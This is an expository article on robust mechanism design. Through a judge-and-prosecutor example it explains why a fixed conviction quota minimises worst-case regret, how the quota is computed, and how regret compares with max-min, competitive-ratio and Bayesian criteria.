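How the sender breaks ties does not matter for the theorem, because under a quota a partially aligned sender is indifferent between two experiments only when they are equally good for the receiver. The same proof works if the receiver gives different weights to the two terms of regret, and Bergemann and colleagues state the theorem for that wider family of criteria.

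### Would it help to ask the sender?

So far the receiver has announced one rule for every sender and learned about the sender only from the experiment she runs. But the sender knows her own aims and options. If the receiver could find out what she is able to investigate, he could match the quota to it, so Bergemann and colleagues allow him to ask her.

In this version, the sender first reports her preferences v and her feasible set Π. Based on the report, the receiver's mechanism selects one of the reported experiments and a rule for acting on its result. The sender can lie about her preferences and leave out experiments, but she cannot report experiments she is unable to run. By the revelation principle, we need only consider mechanisms that give her no reason to misreport.

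Theorem 2 shows that communication of this kind does not help the receiver, because no mechanism that uses the sender's reports has lower worst-case regret than the best quota. In Guo and Shmaya's project-choice model, by contrast, a principal has lower worst-case regret when the agent may propose several projects instead of one.

The earlier proof does not settle this, because reports allow the receiver to offer a menu. Suppose the judge convicts 20 per cent of defendants if the prosecutor says she cannot investigate. His regret is then 0.08 instead of 0.09. If she reports that she has the DNA test, he runs it and lets her choose whether he convicts 15 or 30 per cent. A prosecutor who strongly dislikes convictions chooses 15 per cent, and one who strongly likes them chooses 30 per cent. Each prefers this to the 20 per cent she would get by hiding the test, so both report it.

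But the judge has to honour the lower option. If he convicts only 15 per cent after the DNA test, his regret is 0.138. He would like to raise that option to 25 per cent, but then the prosecutor who dislikes convictions would hide the test again to get 20 per cent. The best lower option is therefore 20 per cent, which leaves him with a regret of 0.106. To reduce it to 0.09, he would have to convict about 22.5 per cent in both cases, which is the quota he started with.

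With only two verdicts, a strong bias can favour only one or the other. With more verdicts, there are more possible directions of bias, but the receiver still cannot design a menu that gives every biased sender something she likes while keeping his own regret low. The general proof shows that, for any menu, there is a direction of bias in which the sender's preferred choice is bad for the receiver.

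Let q₀ now be the frequencies that the mechanism gives to some sender who can run only π₀. As before, Lemma 3 gives a worst-case experiment π₁ at which q₀ does no better than the best quota. The quotas with lower regret than q₀ at π₁ form a convex set, because regret is convex in the quota, and q₀ lies outside this set. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some hyperplane through q₀ separates it from the set. With three actions, the possible quotas are points in a triangle, and the hyperplane is a straight line across it with all the better quotas on one side.

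In symbols, there is a number B(a) for each action such that

if Σ q(a)B(a) ≥ Σ q₀(a)B(a), then R(q, π₁) ≥ R(q₀, π₁).

A list that assigns a number to each action is also a possible bias. The adversary can therefore choose a sender with bias λB who is able to run both π₀ and π₁. She could hide π₁, imitate the sender who has only π₀ and get the frequencies q₀. The mechanism must give her at least as much for an honest report. If q_λ denotes the frequencies it gives her, they must satisfy

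Σ q_λ(a)B(a) ≥ Σ q₀(a)B(a) − M/λ,

where M is the largest possible difference in the part of her payoff that she shares with the receiver.

The term M/λ allows for a sender who accepts slightly less favourable frequencies in return for better decisions. In the courtroom example, M is 1, so the judge could offer a prosecutor with b = −1,000 a conviction rate of up to 20.1 per cent instead of 20 per cent. As λ grows, M/λ shrinks to zero, and in the limit the frequencies lie on the hyperplane or on the side away from the better quotas. Regret at π₁ is then at least as high as under q₀.

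The receiver gets at most U(q_λ, π₁) whichever experiment the mechanism selects, by the same two inequalities as in Theorem 1. Since regret is continuous, strongly biased senders can push it arbitrarily close to the worst-case regret of the best quota, or above it. A strictly better mechanism would have to keep regret below that level by a fixed margin, so none exists. Bergemann and colleagues state this step for a sufficiently large λ; taking the limit makes it precise when the mechanism offers infinitely many options.

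The judge therefore does not need reports. He could ask the prosecutor to list her experiments and select the best one under his quota, but she would have run that experiment anyway.

### Similar results in other settings

It can also be best not to ask in settings other than persuasion. In Frankel's model of delegation, for instance, the school gets its highest guaranteed payoff by imposing a grading curve, without asking the teacher about her preferences.

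Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, look for a general principle behind such results. Their designer has a probability distribution over one part of an agent's private information but not over another. For example, a government may know how much people need public housing and health care without knowing how they would trade one off against the other. It could offer packages that reveal these trade-offs or run two separate programmes that ignore them. Zhang and Zhou show that separate programmes give the government the highest guaranteed payoff.

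Their general condition concerns the types of agent whose incentives are hardest to satisfy. Suppose the designer takes the best mechanism that ignores the unknown part of the agent's information, and identifies one such type for each value of the known part. If satisfying these types is enough to satisfy all the others, she cannot raise her guaranteed payoff by asking about the unknown part. Frankel's result is a special case. The sender with bias λB plays a similar role in Theorem 2 because she is the one who makes the menu unprofitable.

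But the courtroom does not fit the framework directly. Zhang and Zhou assume that the unknown part of the agent's information affects the designer only through the agent's incentives. In the courtroom, the prosecutor's feasible set also determines how good the judge's evidence can be, and therefore the payoff against which the judge measures his regret.

### Other rules can do equally well

The two theorems show that no rule has lower worst-case regret than the best quota, but they leave open whether another rule has the same worst-case regret.

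Suppose the prosecutor fully reveals which of 1,000 defendants are guilty. Under the 22.5 per cent quota, the judge convicts 225 of the 300 who are guilty, so his regret is 0.075. Suppose he instead announces that, after full revelation only, he will convict 220 guilty defendants and 5 innocent ones. His regret after full revelation rises to 0.085, but this is still below the worst-case regret of 0.09, which is unchanged because the two rules differ only after full revelation. The worst-case criterion alone therefore doesn't rule out the new rule, even though the judge sometimes convicts people he knows to be innocent and never gains by doing so.

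The judge has much less freedom over how often he convicts. In the courtroom example, any rule with a worst-case regret below 0.15 must convict equally often after every experiment. If the conviction rate after full revelation differed from the rate after no investigation, some prosecutor able to choose between the two would choose not to investigate, and the judge's regret would be at least 0.3.

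Now suppose the rate were different after some other experiment, which would be worth x to a judge who could respond freely. A prosecutor with a strong enough bias towards the rate after that experiment would run it even if she could reveal everything, leaving the judge with a regret of at least 1 − x. A prosecutor with the opposite bias, who could run only that experiment or nothing, would run nothing, and the judge's regret would be at least x − 0.7. These two lower bounds add up to 0.3, so at least one is 0.15 or more.

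## How large should the quota be?

A fixed quota is the best rule, but the receiver still has to choose which quota to fix. With two actions, the quota is a single number. For the judge, it is q, the share of defendants he convicts. Bergemann and colleagues show what determines this number, assuming that the sender is free to provide no information, as in the courtroom.

### Too few convictions or too many

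When the posterior probability of guilt is μ, convicting instead of acquitting changes the judge's expected payoff by μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1.

Suppose an investigation incriminates a share p of defendants, leaving them with a posterior μ₁ above 0.5, and leaves the rest with a posterior μ₀ below 0.5. A judge who could respond freely would convict exactly p of them. Under a quota he can miss this number in either direction:

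- If q is less than p, he convicts too rarely. He has to acquit a share p − q of defendants whom he would rather convict, and his regret is (p − q)(2μ₁ − 1).
- If q is more than p, he convicts too often. He has to convict a share q − p of defendants whom he would rather acquit, and his regret is (q − p)(1 − 2μ₀).

Bergemann and colleagues call these the left-biased and right-biased errors. The same quota can produce either one, depending on the prosecutor's best option. With a quota of 22.5 per cent, the judge convicts too rarely if the prosecutor's best option is the forensic test, which incriminates 28 per cent of defendants, and his regret is 0.027. If her best option is the footage search, which incriminates 15 per cent, he convicts too often and his regret is 0.049.

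### The worst experiment sorts the states into two groups

To choose a quota, the judge needs to know the largest regret that each error can cause. There are infinitely many possible experiments, but Lemma 4 in Bergemann and colleagues' paper shows that, for any quota, at least one of the worst divides the states into a low group and a high group and reveals only which group the true state is in. The judge therefore needs to check only experiments of this kind.

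Two signals are enough, for a reason similar to the one in classical persuasion. Suppose an investigation sometimes finds strong evidence of guilt and sometimes weaker evidence, and either would persuade the judge to convict. If the prosecutor merges these signals, a judge who can respond freely loses nothing, since he convicts in both cases, but a judge with a quota may lose because he can no longer convict the strong cases ahead of the weak ones. Merging therefore raises the regret of the judge with a quota or leaves it unchanged.

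The two signals should also sort the states as sharply as possible. Let ω be the receiver's gain from taking action 1 instead of action 0 in each state. In the courtroom, where action 1 is conviction, ω is 1 for a guilty defendant and −1 for an innocent one, but it could take many values if crimes varied in seriousness. Now fix the share p of cases that produce the high signal.

If the quota q is below p, regret is (p − q) times the average ω in the high group, so it is largest when that group contains the highest states. If q is above p, regret is (q − p) times the average loss from taking action 1 in the low group, so it is largest when that group contains the lowest states. The same experiment maximizes regret in both cases. It puts every state above some cutoff in the high group and every state below it in the low group, though a state exactly at the cutoff may have to be split between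 them at random.

When the only states are guilt and innocence, one of them usually has to be split between the two groups. Either the incriminated group contains all of the guilty and some of the innocent, or the cleared group contains all of the innocent and some of the guilty. Investigating nothing is the extreme case, where one group is empty. The judge can therefore find his worst case by varying p alone.

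### Balancing the errors

Raising the quota reduces the loss from convicting too rarely, because fewer investigations incriminate more defendants than the quota allows, and those that do exceed it by less. For the same reasons, it increases the loss from convicting too often.

The judge can never convict too often if the quota is zero, or too rarely if it is one. The best quota, according to Proposition 3 in Bergemann and colleagues' paper, lies in between, where the two errors are equally bad in their worst cases. At any other quota, one error has a worse worst case, and the judge could lower his worst-case regret by moving the quota slightly to reduce that error.

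If each action is better in some state, the best quota is therefore never zero or one. There is also only one best quota, unless the receiver is indifferent between the actions at the prior, in which case the result does not guarantee uniqueness.

Similar arithmetic appears in medicine. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who must divide patients between treatments A and B. The average outcome lies somewhere between L_A and U_A for treatment A and between L_B and U_B for treatment B, and either might turn out to be better. To minimise worst-case regret, the planner gives treatment B to this share of patients:

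(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

For example, suppose A cures exactly 50 per cent of patients and B cures between 40 and 80 per cent. Under the formula, three-quarters of patients receive B. If B turns out to cure 80 per cent, the quarter who received A each lose a 0.3 chance of a cure, for an average loss of 0.075. If B cures only 40 per cent, the three-quarters who received B each lose 0.1, and the average loss is again 0.075. Giving everyone the same treatment would risk an average loss of 0.3 with A or 0.1 with B.

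A judge with a quota is in much the same position as this planner. The prosecutor's bias no longer affects him, so he only has to worry about how good the evidence will be. His calculation is harder only because his worst cases can change with the quota, whereas the planner's are always the two ends of the range.

### The judge's quota, worked in full

Take convicting too rarely first. The worst test incriminates all of the guilty and perhaps some of the innocent, so p is at least 0.3 and the posterior after an incriminating result is 0.3/p. The judge's regret is

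(p − q)(0.6/p − 1) = 0.6 + q − p − 0.6q/p.

Adding innocent people to the incriminated group has two opposite effects. The judge has to acquit more people whom he would like to convict, but he has less reason to convict each of them. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = √(0.6q), and the regret is then

(√0.6 − √q)².

This holds for quotas from 0.15 to 0.6. Below 0.15, the formula for p gives a value less than 0.3, so the worst test is full revelation and the regret is 0.3 − q.

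For convicting too often, the worst investigation proves that a share p of defendants are guilty, where p is at most 0.3, and reveals nothing more about the others. Their posterior probability of guilt is (0.3 − p)/(1 − p), and the judge's regret is

(q − p)(0.4 + p)/(1 − p).

Proving guilt in more cases again has two effects on regret. Each proven case fills a place in the quota, so the judge has to convict fewer of the others. But the others are then more likely to be innocent, so each forced conviction adds more regret. For quotas up to 2/7, or about 28.6 per cent, the first effect is always at least as large as the second, so the worst case is no investigation (p = 0), with a regret of 0.4q. For somewhat higher quotas, the worst investigation proves guilt in a few cases, and the regret is (√1.4 − √(1 − q))².

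At the best quota the two regrets are equal:

0.4q = (√0.6 − √q)².

Taking square roots gives √0.4 × √q = √0.6 − √q, and so

q = 0.6/(1 + √0.4)² ≈ 0.225.

This lies between 0.15 and 2/7, so both formulas apply. The judge's worst-case regret is 0.4q, or about 0.090, compared with 0.30 under the myopic rule. The next table shows how this regret changes with the quota.

| Conviction quota | Worst regret from convicting too rarely | Worst regret from convicting too often | Worst-case regret |
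|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 15% | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
| 22.5% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 25% | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 30% | 0.051 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.227 | 0.227 |

The judge does not need to get the quota exactly right. Any quota between 15 and 30 per cent has at most half the worst-case regret of the myopic rule. But a quota of 50 per cent is not much better than following the evidence.

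At the best quota, the two worst cases are no investigation and the DNA test, as in the optimality proof. For the test, the formula p = √(0.6q) gives 36.8 per cent, so the posterior after an incriminating result is 0.3/p = (1 + √0.4)/2, or about 0.816.

A flawed test can cause more regret than a perfect one. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants and a quota that allows 225 convictions. After full revelation, the judge has to acquit 75 people who are certainly guilty, so he loses 75 just verdicts. After the DNA test, he has to acquit about 143 people, at an average loss of 0.63 just verdicts each, or 90 in total. After the prosecutor's classical signal, he has to acquit 375 people whom he would be willing to convict, but he loses nothing because each is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The DNA test causes the most regret because the judge has to acquit many people whom he has fairly good grounds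 to convict.

Bergemann and colleagues weight the two terms of regret, as γU* − (1 − γ)U. Setting γ to 1/2 gives half of plain regret, so their formulas put the judge's worst case at 0.045 instead of 0.090. The best quota is the same, since halving every regret does not change which quota has the smallest worst-case regret. No simple formula gives the best quota for all values of γ and all payoffs, so they plot it as a heat map, but the algebra is short with plain regret and two equally bad errors.

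### How the quota changes with the prior

Suppose half the defendants are guilty. For a quota q between 25 and 75 per cent, the same steps give a worst-case regret of (1 − √q)² from convicting too rarely and (1 − √(1 − q))² from convicting too often. The two are equal when q is one half, which gives the judge a worst-case regret of 3/2 − √2, or about 0.086, compared with 0.5 under the myopic rule.

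With no investigation the judge has no regret, because at even odds every verdict is equally good. The worst cases are now two tests. One incriminates 70.7 per cent of defendants, leaving them with a 0.707 probability of guilt, and clears the rest completely. Its mirror image proves the guilt of 29.3 per cent and leaves the rest with a 0.293 probability of guilt.

The next table gives the best quota for several priors.

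| Share of defendants who are guilty | Best conviction quota | Worst-case regret, best quota | Worst-case regret, myopic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.076 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 35.9% | 0.087 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.086 | 0.50 |

For a prior ρ of up to about 0.33, the best quota is (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − 2ρ). For a prior above one half, the best quota is one minus the best quota for 1 − ρ. The best quota for a prior of 0.3 is 22.5 per cent, so a judge who thinks that 70 per cent of defendants are guilty should convict 77.5 per cent.

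When most defendants are innocent, the best quota is lower than the share who are guilty, because the judge has to allow for a prosecutor who can reveal nothing. The lower the prior, the more the judge loses from each conviction without evidence.

### Better payoffs from an action

The quota rises with the prior because a higher prior makes conviction more attractive. Proposition 4 in Bergemann and colleagues' paper generalises this for plain regret, using the distribution of ω, the gain from taking action 1 instead of action 0. If, for every level, ω is at least as likely to exceed that level under a new distribution as under the old one, the new distribution "first-order stochastically dominates" the old one, and the best quota for action 1 is at least as high as before.

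When the gains from conviction are higher, the judge loses more by acquitting people in the high group and less by convicting people in the low group. Convicting too rarely is then the more serious error at the old quota, so he has to raise the quota until the two errors are equally serious again.

For example, suppose the prior is still 0.3 but the gain from convicting a guilty defendant rather than acquitting them rises from 1 to 2. The best quota then rises from 22.5 to 37.8 per cent. This is more than the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty, because the judge now minds freeing a guilty person twice as much as convicting an innocent one.

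### More dispersed payoffs

A change can also leave the average gain where it was but make the gains more unequal, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread. Proposition 5 shows that the effect on the quota depends on which states become more unequal:

- If the gains are more dispersed among the states where conviction is better, the best conviction quota falls or stays the same.
- If the losses are more dispersed among the states where acquittal is better, it rises or stays the same.

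To see why it can fall, suppose the prior is again 0.3, so 300 of every 1,000 defendants are guilty. Of those 300, 50 are dangerous and 250 have committed minor offences. Convicting a dangerous offender is worth 5 more than acquitting one, and convicting a minor offender is worth only 0.2 more. The average gain from convicting a guilty defendant is still 1.

The worst regret from convicting too rarely does not change, because the worst test puts all of the guilty in the same group and only their average matters. But the worst regret from convicting too often is now larger, because an investigation might identify the 50 dangerous offenders and reveal nothing about the other 950 defendants. The judge loses 0.68 on average by convicting one of those 950, compared with 0.4 by convicting a random defendant without any investigation. If he kept the old quota, his worst-case regret would rise to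 0.120. Lowering the quota to 20.3 per cent minimises his worst-case regret, at 0.105.

Suppose instead that the guilty are all alike but the innocent differ. The harm from a wrongful conviction is 0.2 for half of the innocent, who would pay a small fine, and 1.8 for the other half, who would go to prison. The worst case of convicting too often depends only on the average harm, so it is unchanged for any given quota. But a test could now incriminate all of the guilty together with the innocent people who would only be fined. The judge would want to convict this whole group, which makes up 65 per cent of defendants, and a low quota would prevent him from doing so, so the best quota rises to 30.5 per cent.

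Bergemann and colleagues interpret this to mean that the receiver should use an action less when its advantage over the alternative becomes less clear. Regret depends on the difference between the two actions' payoffs, and either action can make that difference more dispersed, so this is not the same as avoiding risky actions.

In the example with dangerous offenders, convicting any guilty person might be worth 1, while acquitting a dangerous offender is worth −4 and acquitting a minor one is worth 0.8. The gain from convicting rather than acquitting is still 5 for a dangerous offender and 0.2 for a minor one. Acquitting a guilty person is still worth 0 on average, but it is now risky, whereas convicting one is not. Yet the best conviction quota is again 20.3 per cent, so the quota for acquittal, the riskier action, rises from 77.5 to 79.7 per cent. The judge can accept this higher quota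 because he convicts the dangerous offenders first whenever an investigation identifies them, and a conviction quota of 20.3 per cent is more than enough to cover them all.

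## Why minimise regret rather than maximise the guaranteed payoff?

The 22.5 per cent quota is best for a judge who wants the lowest worst-case regret. He could reasonably want something else. Economists and statisticians have proposed four main ways to choose a rule without knowing whom one will face:

- **A prior over senders.** The receiver gives a probability to every combination of aims and options the sender might have, and picks the rule with the highest average payoff.
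- **Max-min.** He picks the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff, meaning its payoff against the worst sender for that rule.
- **Competitive ratio.** He picks the rule that secures the largest share of the fully informed payoff in every case.
- **Minimax regret.** He picks the rule with the lowest worst-case regret, the criterion behind the 22.5 per cent quota.

### One formula for three criteria

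In *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023) show that the last three belong to a single family when a seller does not know what bidders will pay. They multiply the fully informed payoff U* by a weight, here called w, subtract the actual payoff U, and look for the rule that minimises the worst case of wU* − U.

When w is 1, wU* − U is regret. When w is 0, only −U is left, so the seller maximises her guaranteed payoff. The competitive ratio lies in between. A rule secures at least a share w of the informed payoff exactly when wU* − U is never above zero, so the best ratio is the largest w for which some rule achieves this.

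The weighted regret of Bergemann and colleagues, γU* − (1 − γ)U, belongs to the same family, with w = γ/(1 − γ). Max-min corresponds to γ = 0, and their theorem covers all 0 ≤ γ < 1. A quota is therefore optimal under all three criteria, and the choice between them affects only its size.

For the judge, the calculation is short because the two worst cases stay the same for every w above 0 and up to 1: no investigation, and the DNA test that incriminates 36.8 per cent of defendants. With a conviction quota of q, he gets 0.7 − 0.4q in the first case and 0.7 + 0.632q in the second, where full knowledge of the prosecutor would have given him 0.7 and 0.932. Setting wU* − U equal in the two cases gives

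0.7w − 0.7 + 0.4q = 0.932w − 0.7 − 0.632q, so q ≈ 0.225w.

The quota is therefore 22.5 per cent for regret and zero for max-min. For the competitive ratio, both sides must also equal zero, which happens at w = 0.886 and q = 0.199. The next table compares the three quotas with the myopic rule.

| Rule | Chosen by | Guaranteed payoff | Worst-case share of informed payoff | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
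| Quota of 0% | Max-min | 0.700 | 70.0% | 0.300 |
| Quota of 19.9% | Competitive ratio | 0.620 | 88.6% | 0.108 |
| Quota of 22.5% | Regret | 0.610 | 87.1% | 0.090 |
| Myopic rule | Max-min (tied) | 0.700 | 70.0% | 0.300 |

### What a guarantee leaves out

Several rules are optimal under max-min, including the quota of zero. It guarantees the judge 0.7, and no rule can guarantee more because the prosecutor may be unable to investigate. The myopic rule also guarantees 0.7, as does acquitting unless the prosecutor fully reveals the truth. These rules are therefore tied under max-min, even though a prosecutor who is willing and able to reveal the truth would give the judge 1 under the myopic rule and 0.7 if the judge acquits everyone.

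The problem remains even when the guaranteed minimum is higher. If the law required the forensic test in every case, the max-min quota would be 28 per cent, the share of defendants whom that test incriminates. Both this quota and the myopic rule would guarantee 0.84.

A judge who maximises his guaranteed payoff (the max-min criterion) must plan for the worst sender, who has nothing to offer, and against her his rule can only avoid harm. The same problem arises in other models. In *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, the seller knows only the lowest and highest amounts that bidders might pay. Her revenue is lowest when every bidder is at the bottom of the range, so max-min yields no interesting conclusions about the auction. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study someone who must interpret data of unknown quality. They reject max-min because it would lead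 that person to assume the data are worthless and ignore them.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a similar failure in infrastructure planning. If every plan does badly in one disaster scenario, a planner who minimises the highest possible cost will choose the plan that does slightly better in that scenario, even if it is much worse in all the others. A planner who minimises regret avoids this by basing the decision on the scenarios in which the choice of plan makes a difference.

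They also simulated a small decision problem with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing all six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when the planner minimised the highest cost and 0.329 when the planner minimised the highest regret. It would have been 0.325 if the planner had known that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the average cost. Minimising regret therefore achieved most of the reduction that knowing the probabilities would have allowed, though in a problem with no structure.

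However, when the prosecutor finds nothing, a regret-minimising judge with a 22.5 per cent quota convicts 22 or 23 of every 100 defendants by lottery, and about 16 of those convicted are innocent. The max-min judge never does this. Someone who finds convictions without evidence intolerable has a good reason to prefer the guarantee, or to count a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal, which also lowers the regret-minimising quota.

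### The ratio depends on where zero is

The competitive ratio gives nearly the same quota as regret in the example only because a just verdict is worth 1 and an unjust one 0. Suppose instead that the judge values an acquittal at 0, convicting a guilty defendant at 1 and convicting an innocent one at −1. The judge's problem is essentially the same, because the difference in payoff between the two verdicts is unchanged in each state, but every expected payoff falls by 0.7.

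Regret is unchanged, since both of its terms fall by 0.7, and the max-min rule is still to acquit everyone. But the ratio criterion now requires a quota of zero, because with no investigation the informed payoff is 0 and any positive quota gives the judge a negative payoff. The share guaranteed by a zero quota is also zero, since a judge who acquits everyone gets 0 when full revelation would have been worth 0.3.

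Adding 1 to all the original payoffs instead raises the best ratio to 95 per cent and the quota to 21.4 per cent. In general, if acquitting everyone is worth B, the best ratio is B/(B + 0.09) and the quota is 22.5 per cent of defendants times that ratio. By moving the zero point, the judge could justify any quota from zero to just under 22.5 per cent. The ratio makes sense in an auction, where the seller's revenue has a natural zero, but a court's payoffs have no natural zero.

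Regret is also unaffected by costs that vary across scenarios but not with the decision. Anderson and Zachary give the example of a planner who decides how much electricity generating capacity Britain needs. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever the planner builds. That bill is hard to estimate and could determine which plan has the lowest worst-case cost, but it cancels out when each plan's regret is calculated.

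### How much depends on the criterion

A rule designed for one criterion can do badly on another. In *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024) measured this for a seller who sets a price, possibly at random, without knowing the distribution of buyers' valuations. They scored each rule by how close it came to the best achievable result on each criterion. When the seller knew the average valuation and an upper limit, the regret-minimising rule achieved as little as 45 per cent of the best guaranteed revenue and 44 per cent of the best ratio. The max-min rule scored as low as 58 per cent on regret.

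They then searched for a rule that does well on all three criteria, and found one that always scores at least 92 per cent. The compromise does less well with other kinds of information, and can score as low as 58 per cent if the seller knows only a lower and an upper limit on valuations.

On the same scale, the judge's 22.5 per cent quota scores 87 per cent on the guarantee and 98 per cent on the ratio, while the max-min quota scores only 30 per cent on regret. A quota of 20.7 per cent would score at least 88 per cent on all three. Once the judge has settled on sensible payoffs, choosing between regret and the ratio therefore makes little difference, whereas choosing max-min would make a much larger one.

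### The irrelevant option

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, and critics soon found that it had an awkward property. Suppose a statute lets the judge choose only among quotas of 0, 20 and 30 per cent, and the prosecutor can either find nothing or reveal everything. Following Savage, we measure the judge's regret against the best permitted quota.

| Quota | Payoff, no investigation | Payoff, full revelation | Worst regret, all three permitted | Worst regret, 0% forbidden |
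|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

He chooses 20 per cent when all three quotas are permitted. If the legislature then forbids the quota of zero, which he was not going to use, he switches to 30 per cent. This violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle that removing an option nobody would choose should not change the choice. Max-min satisfies the principle because it scores each option on its own. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same comparison for players in games, where the violation means that no fixed ranking of the options can describe a regret minimiser's behaviour.

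Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the single cheapest in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed extra option can make it the regret-minimising choice. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which network projects to start, so a firm with a stake in the outcome could propose a project merely to change how the others compare.

They also prove a result about any rule that scores options by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls as regret rises. If there are at least three options and the rule respects the independence principle, it is equivalent to giving each scenario a probability and minimising the expected loss. A decision-maker who uses such a rule must therefore accept either probabilities or occasional reversals.

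Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, asks which principles lead to minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary count eight in his list, two of which are weaker versions of independence. One requires that adding an option not change the choice among the existing ones when no option's outcome depends on the scenario. The other requires the same when, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Neither principle applies to the quota of zero in the table, because outcomes depend on the prosecutor and no other quota does as well as zero when she finds nothing.

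Stoye takes a reversal as a sign that the person faces "ambiguity", or uncertainty without known probabilities, because someone who knows the probabilities has no reason to reverse a choice. On this view, the principle is a reasonable demand only when the decision-maker has probabilities to work with.

A more direct reply is that Bergemann and colleagues measure the judge's regret against the best he could have achieved with any rule, not just those on a shortlist, if he had known which prosecutor he faced. If a statute forbids some rules but he keeps this benchmark, the regret and ranking of the remaining rules don't change. In the example, he would choose 20 per cent with or without the quota of zero. A new verdict could still change his choice by raising what a fully informed judge could achieve. But the prosecutor does not write the list of verdicts, and the judge has already allowed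 for every experiment she might have, so she cannot manipulate him as a firm might manipulate a planner.

### The case for a prior

Three years after proposing minimax regret, Savage published the best-known argument against it. He showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of plausible axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a subjective probability for every possibility. A Bayesian would therefore tell the judge to assign probabilities to the possible prosecutors, as he does to guilt, and this advice is hard to reject when the judge has evidence about them.

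Suppose the judge knows from court records that half of all prosecutors can find nothing, that the other half can run any experiment, and that hardly any of them dislike convictions. He should then demand full revelation and threaten to acquit otherwise. He gets 0.7 from the first group and 1 from the second, an average of 0.85, which is as much as he would get if he knew every prosecutor's aims and options. With the 22.5 per cent quota he would average 0.77, giving up about eight just verdicts in every hundred cases to protect himself against kinds of prosecutor that are rare or absent in the records.

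The threat depends on the accuracy of the records. If even the best investigation is wrong once in a hundred cases, no prosecutor can comply and the judge's average payoff falls to 0.70, while the quota still gives him 0.76. A careful Bayesian judge would have allowed for imperfect tests and demanded slightly less than perfection. But his prior would have to describe every set of experiments a prosecutor might have, together with her bias, and small mistakes in it can greatly reduce his payoff.

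Guo and Shmaya name two situations in which a decision-maker has little basis for such a prior. The decision-maker may be facing a problem for the first time, or may oversee many problems that differ too much for one to be a guide to the next, as when a university approves appointments in dozens of departments. They also argue that minimising regret is often mathematically easier, so theorists can use it to answer questions that are intractable with a prior, though this is a weaker reason for a judge to use regret than for a theorist.

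The judge can use partial evidence even without a full prior. Suppose he knows that at least half of all prosecutors can reveal everything, but knows nothing about the rest or about anybody's bias. He can then choose the quota with the lowest expected regret in the worst case consistent with what he knows. For quotas up to 30 per cent, this worst-case expected regret is half of 0.3 − q plus half of the earlier worst-case regret. Its minimum is 0.060, at q = 0.3, compared with 0.083 if he keeps the 22.5 per cent quota. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a finer compromise, in which the decision-maker considers many probability distributions but gives some more weight than others.

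### The prior hidden in the worst case

Minimising regret still involves a prior. A standard result is that a minimax rule is also a best response to a particular prior, the "least favourable" one. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, build on this result and suggest checking whether anyone could believe that prior.

Under the judge's least favourable prior, 61 per cent of prosecutors cannot investigate. The other 39 per cent can choose whether to run the DNA test and, because they dislike convictions, always choose the option that leads to fewer. If the judge convicts more often after the test than without it, they never run it. If he does not, his gain from the test at most offsets his loss from convicting people without evidence. Whatever his rule, his average payoff is at most 0.7. If he had known each prosecutor's options, it would have been 0.61 ×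 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.932 = 0.79. The difference, 0.09, is the worst-case regret of the best quota.

So the judge who adopts a 22.5 per cent quota acts as if every prosecutor with a good test were desperate to avoid convictions. That assumption is absurd in most courts. He need not believe it to use the quota, but if he has evidence against it, the quota protects him from a danger he probably doesn't face.

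Lim and Park's main example shows how badly the hidden prior can fit the data. In a medical trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recover with an old treatment and 99 of 100 with a new one. A known minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by its recoveries minus half its patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule selects the old one. Under every least favourable prior for this problem, the recovery rates differ by about 2 percentage points, whereas in the data they differ by 44. The rule is designed for trials that assign patients by coin toss, which would almost never produce such unequal groups. But in simulations, Lim and Park also find conflicts between the rule and a standard statistical test in ordinary samples, particularly when recovery rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

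They conclude that a researcher who has seen the data will want to abandon the rule. To avoid this, they propose criteria that apply the worst case only to the possibilities the researcher still takes seriously after seeing the data.

The judge will be tempted in the same way to convict all 368 defendants out of 1,000 whom the DNA test incriminates, instead of 225. But the prosecutor, unlike the statistician's trial, reacts to the decision-maker's plans. If she expects the judge to give in, she faces a myopic judge, and his worst-case regret returns to 0.3. Lim and Park accept that a decision-maker with an outside means of commitment can stick to the rule, and the model assumes that the judge has one.

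Guarding against the worst case slows learning even when the worst case never occurs. In the simplest version of Che and colleagues' model, a decision-maker thinks two states equally likely and sees one signal, which may be worthless or conclusive. The belief that minimises worst-case regret is 3/4, halfway between ignoring the signal (1/2) and trusting it completely (1). With more signals of the same fixed quality, the cautious decision-maker eventually learns the truth, but the error shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of signals. For someone who knows the quality, it shrinks exponentially in the number of signals. Doubling the exponent therefore takes the cautious decision-maker four times as much data instead of twice as much.

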